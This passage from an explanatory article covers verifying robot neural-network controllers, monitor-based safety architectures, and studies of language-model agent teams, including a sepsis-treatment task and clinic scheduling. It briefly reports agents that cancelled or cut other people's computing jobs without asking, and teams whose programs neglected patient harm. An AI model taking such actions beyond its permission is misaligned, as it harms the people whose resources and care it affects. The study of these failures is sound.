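and the robot's speed is (a − b)/2 metres per second. Each neuron is either at zero or active, which leaves only three possible cases. The speed is 0 up to a distance of 2 metres, (d − 2)/2 between 2 and 6 metres, and 2 metres per second beyond that. So the robot always stops if another is within 2 metres, and this proof covers every possible distance.

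Two such robots can still collide if they run the network too rarely. Suppose they drive straight towards each other and run it once per second. From 6 metres apart, each moves 2 metres, and they stop with 2 metres between them. They never come closer than that from any greater starting distance. But if they run the network only once every two seconds, each travels up to 4 metres between decisions, and from 6 metres apart they crash.

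For k neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, although many are impossible and programs can rule out others in large groups. In 2017, the program Reluplex proved safety properties of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Later programs can handle far larger networks, but mostly for narrower questions, such as whether a small change to one particular input could change the output. Checking a group of robots is a bigger problem because every robot runs the network at every step. Following ten robots with 300 neurons each for 20 steps means checking 60,000 neurons.

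If a network is too large to verify, the designer can limit its influence. In the Simplex architecture, which the 2019 survey describes, an unverified controller normally drives the robot. A monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller if it detects that the robot is about to violate a safety property. The proof then has to cover only the monitor and the simpler controller.

### Rules written as prompts

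When designers build groups of language-model agents, they write the agents' rules as prompts. A prompt doesn't fix an agent's next action, because the model uses all the text so far to calculate probabilities for the next word or word fragment, picks one and repeats.

In principle, this is a Markov chain whose states are texts, but it is far too large to use. With 100,000 possible fragments, even a text of 100 fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, and agents often work with texts of many thousands of fragments. Nobody knows how to group these texts into a manageable number of states that lead to the same behaviour. Ignoring the probabilities doesn't help, because almost every continuation has some chance of occurring. An exhaustive check would then show that the agent may do anything its tools allow, whatever the prompt says.

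Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents needed information that a partner would write to a shared store. All of them checked the store at the start, when it was still empty. Without a certain clause in the prompt, none of 100 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked again after the partner had written to it. With the clause, 99 of 100 did, and 97 of 100 did in a second implementation. With agents based on Claude Sonnet 5, the partner instead never wrote anything in 86 to 90 of 100 cases. A designer who changes the prompt or the model therefore needs to repeat the tests.

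### Teams with a common goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

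In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not send each other messages. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and at most five for two less capable models.

A second task was to build a news recommender that attracts readers without spreading misinformation. This time, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A designer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or from the same team's results on the other task.

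Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap, and neither did group chats or mutual reviews. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code. This brought the teams close to the single agent on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind on the recommender. The tie-break for the two trains similarly works by giving one agent a different rule from the other.

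To find out what caused the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had another language model read the transcripts of the sepsis task and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but only four points higher after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This fits diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others.

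The evidence has two weaknesses. The model that labelled the transcripts knew the final result of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

### Agents that serve different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person but share a limited resource. They compared teams of agents that could message each other with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a budget for computing jobs. In another, agents had to get software changes tested and merged before a deadline. In a third, agents tried to book urgent appointments at a full clinic, which meant moving routine appointments and rebooking those patients.

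| Setting and measure | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software changes, share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, share of urgent cases handled successfully | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

Group size mattered, as it does for robots. In the budget setting, 66% of the agents based on Sonnet 5 took any action when in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of 16. Groups that failed to act also scored lower. Agents based on some other models acted too freely, often cancelling or reducing other people's jobs without asking.

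At the clinic, lack of information was not the main obstacle for Opus 5. When it failed a patient whose details had arrived in several separate calls, some agent knew all the relevant facts 80% of the time. Agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In a direct comparison, teams without messaging did better than teams with it (81.0% against 69.5%), though they could still share information through patient notes.

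Better instructions solved much of this problem. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending a call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the original coordinators. In the software setting, telling Opus 5 agents which changes had priority was enough to bring them to about 97% of the best possible value.

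Instructions to individual agents can produce the intended group behaviour, but the ones that worked were specific to each setting, and Paliskara and colleagues could write them only after studying how the agents failed. Sharing responsibility equally had failed in the sepsis task, perhaps because it didn't specify who should do what, whereas the clinic's instructions specified what each agent should do with its current patient.

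### Checking the protocol around the agents

A model checker can analyse the software through which agents act, even though it can't analyse their prompts. The designer replaces each agent with a simple process that may take any action the software permits. If no computation of the resulting model violates the property, then no agent can violate it, whatever its prompt or language model, as long as the software works as described. In ATL-Γ terms, the empty coalition guarantees the property. TraceFix, the tool by Xia and colleagues, checks protocols of this kind.

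Software can also enforce useful habits. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, one measure that helped was a check that makes an agent read its peers' messages before it commits to an action. A model checker could prove that every agent opens its messages before committing, but not that it will take them into account.

Liveness properties are harder to guarantee in this way, because an unconstrained agent may do nothing, as most agents did in the groups of 16. The designer can have ordinary software take the decisive step by a fixed rule. For example, the clinic's booking system could move a routine appointment itself if an urgent patient is still unbooked ten minutes before the deadline. A model checker can then prove that every urgent patient the system knows about gets an appointment, provided there is still a routine one to move.
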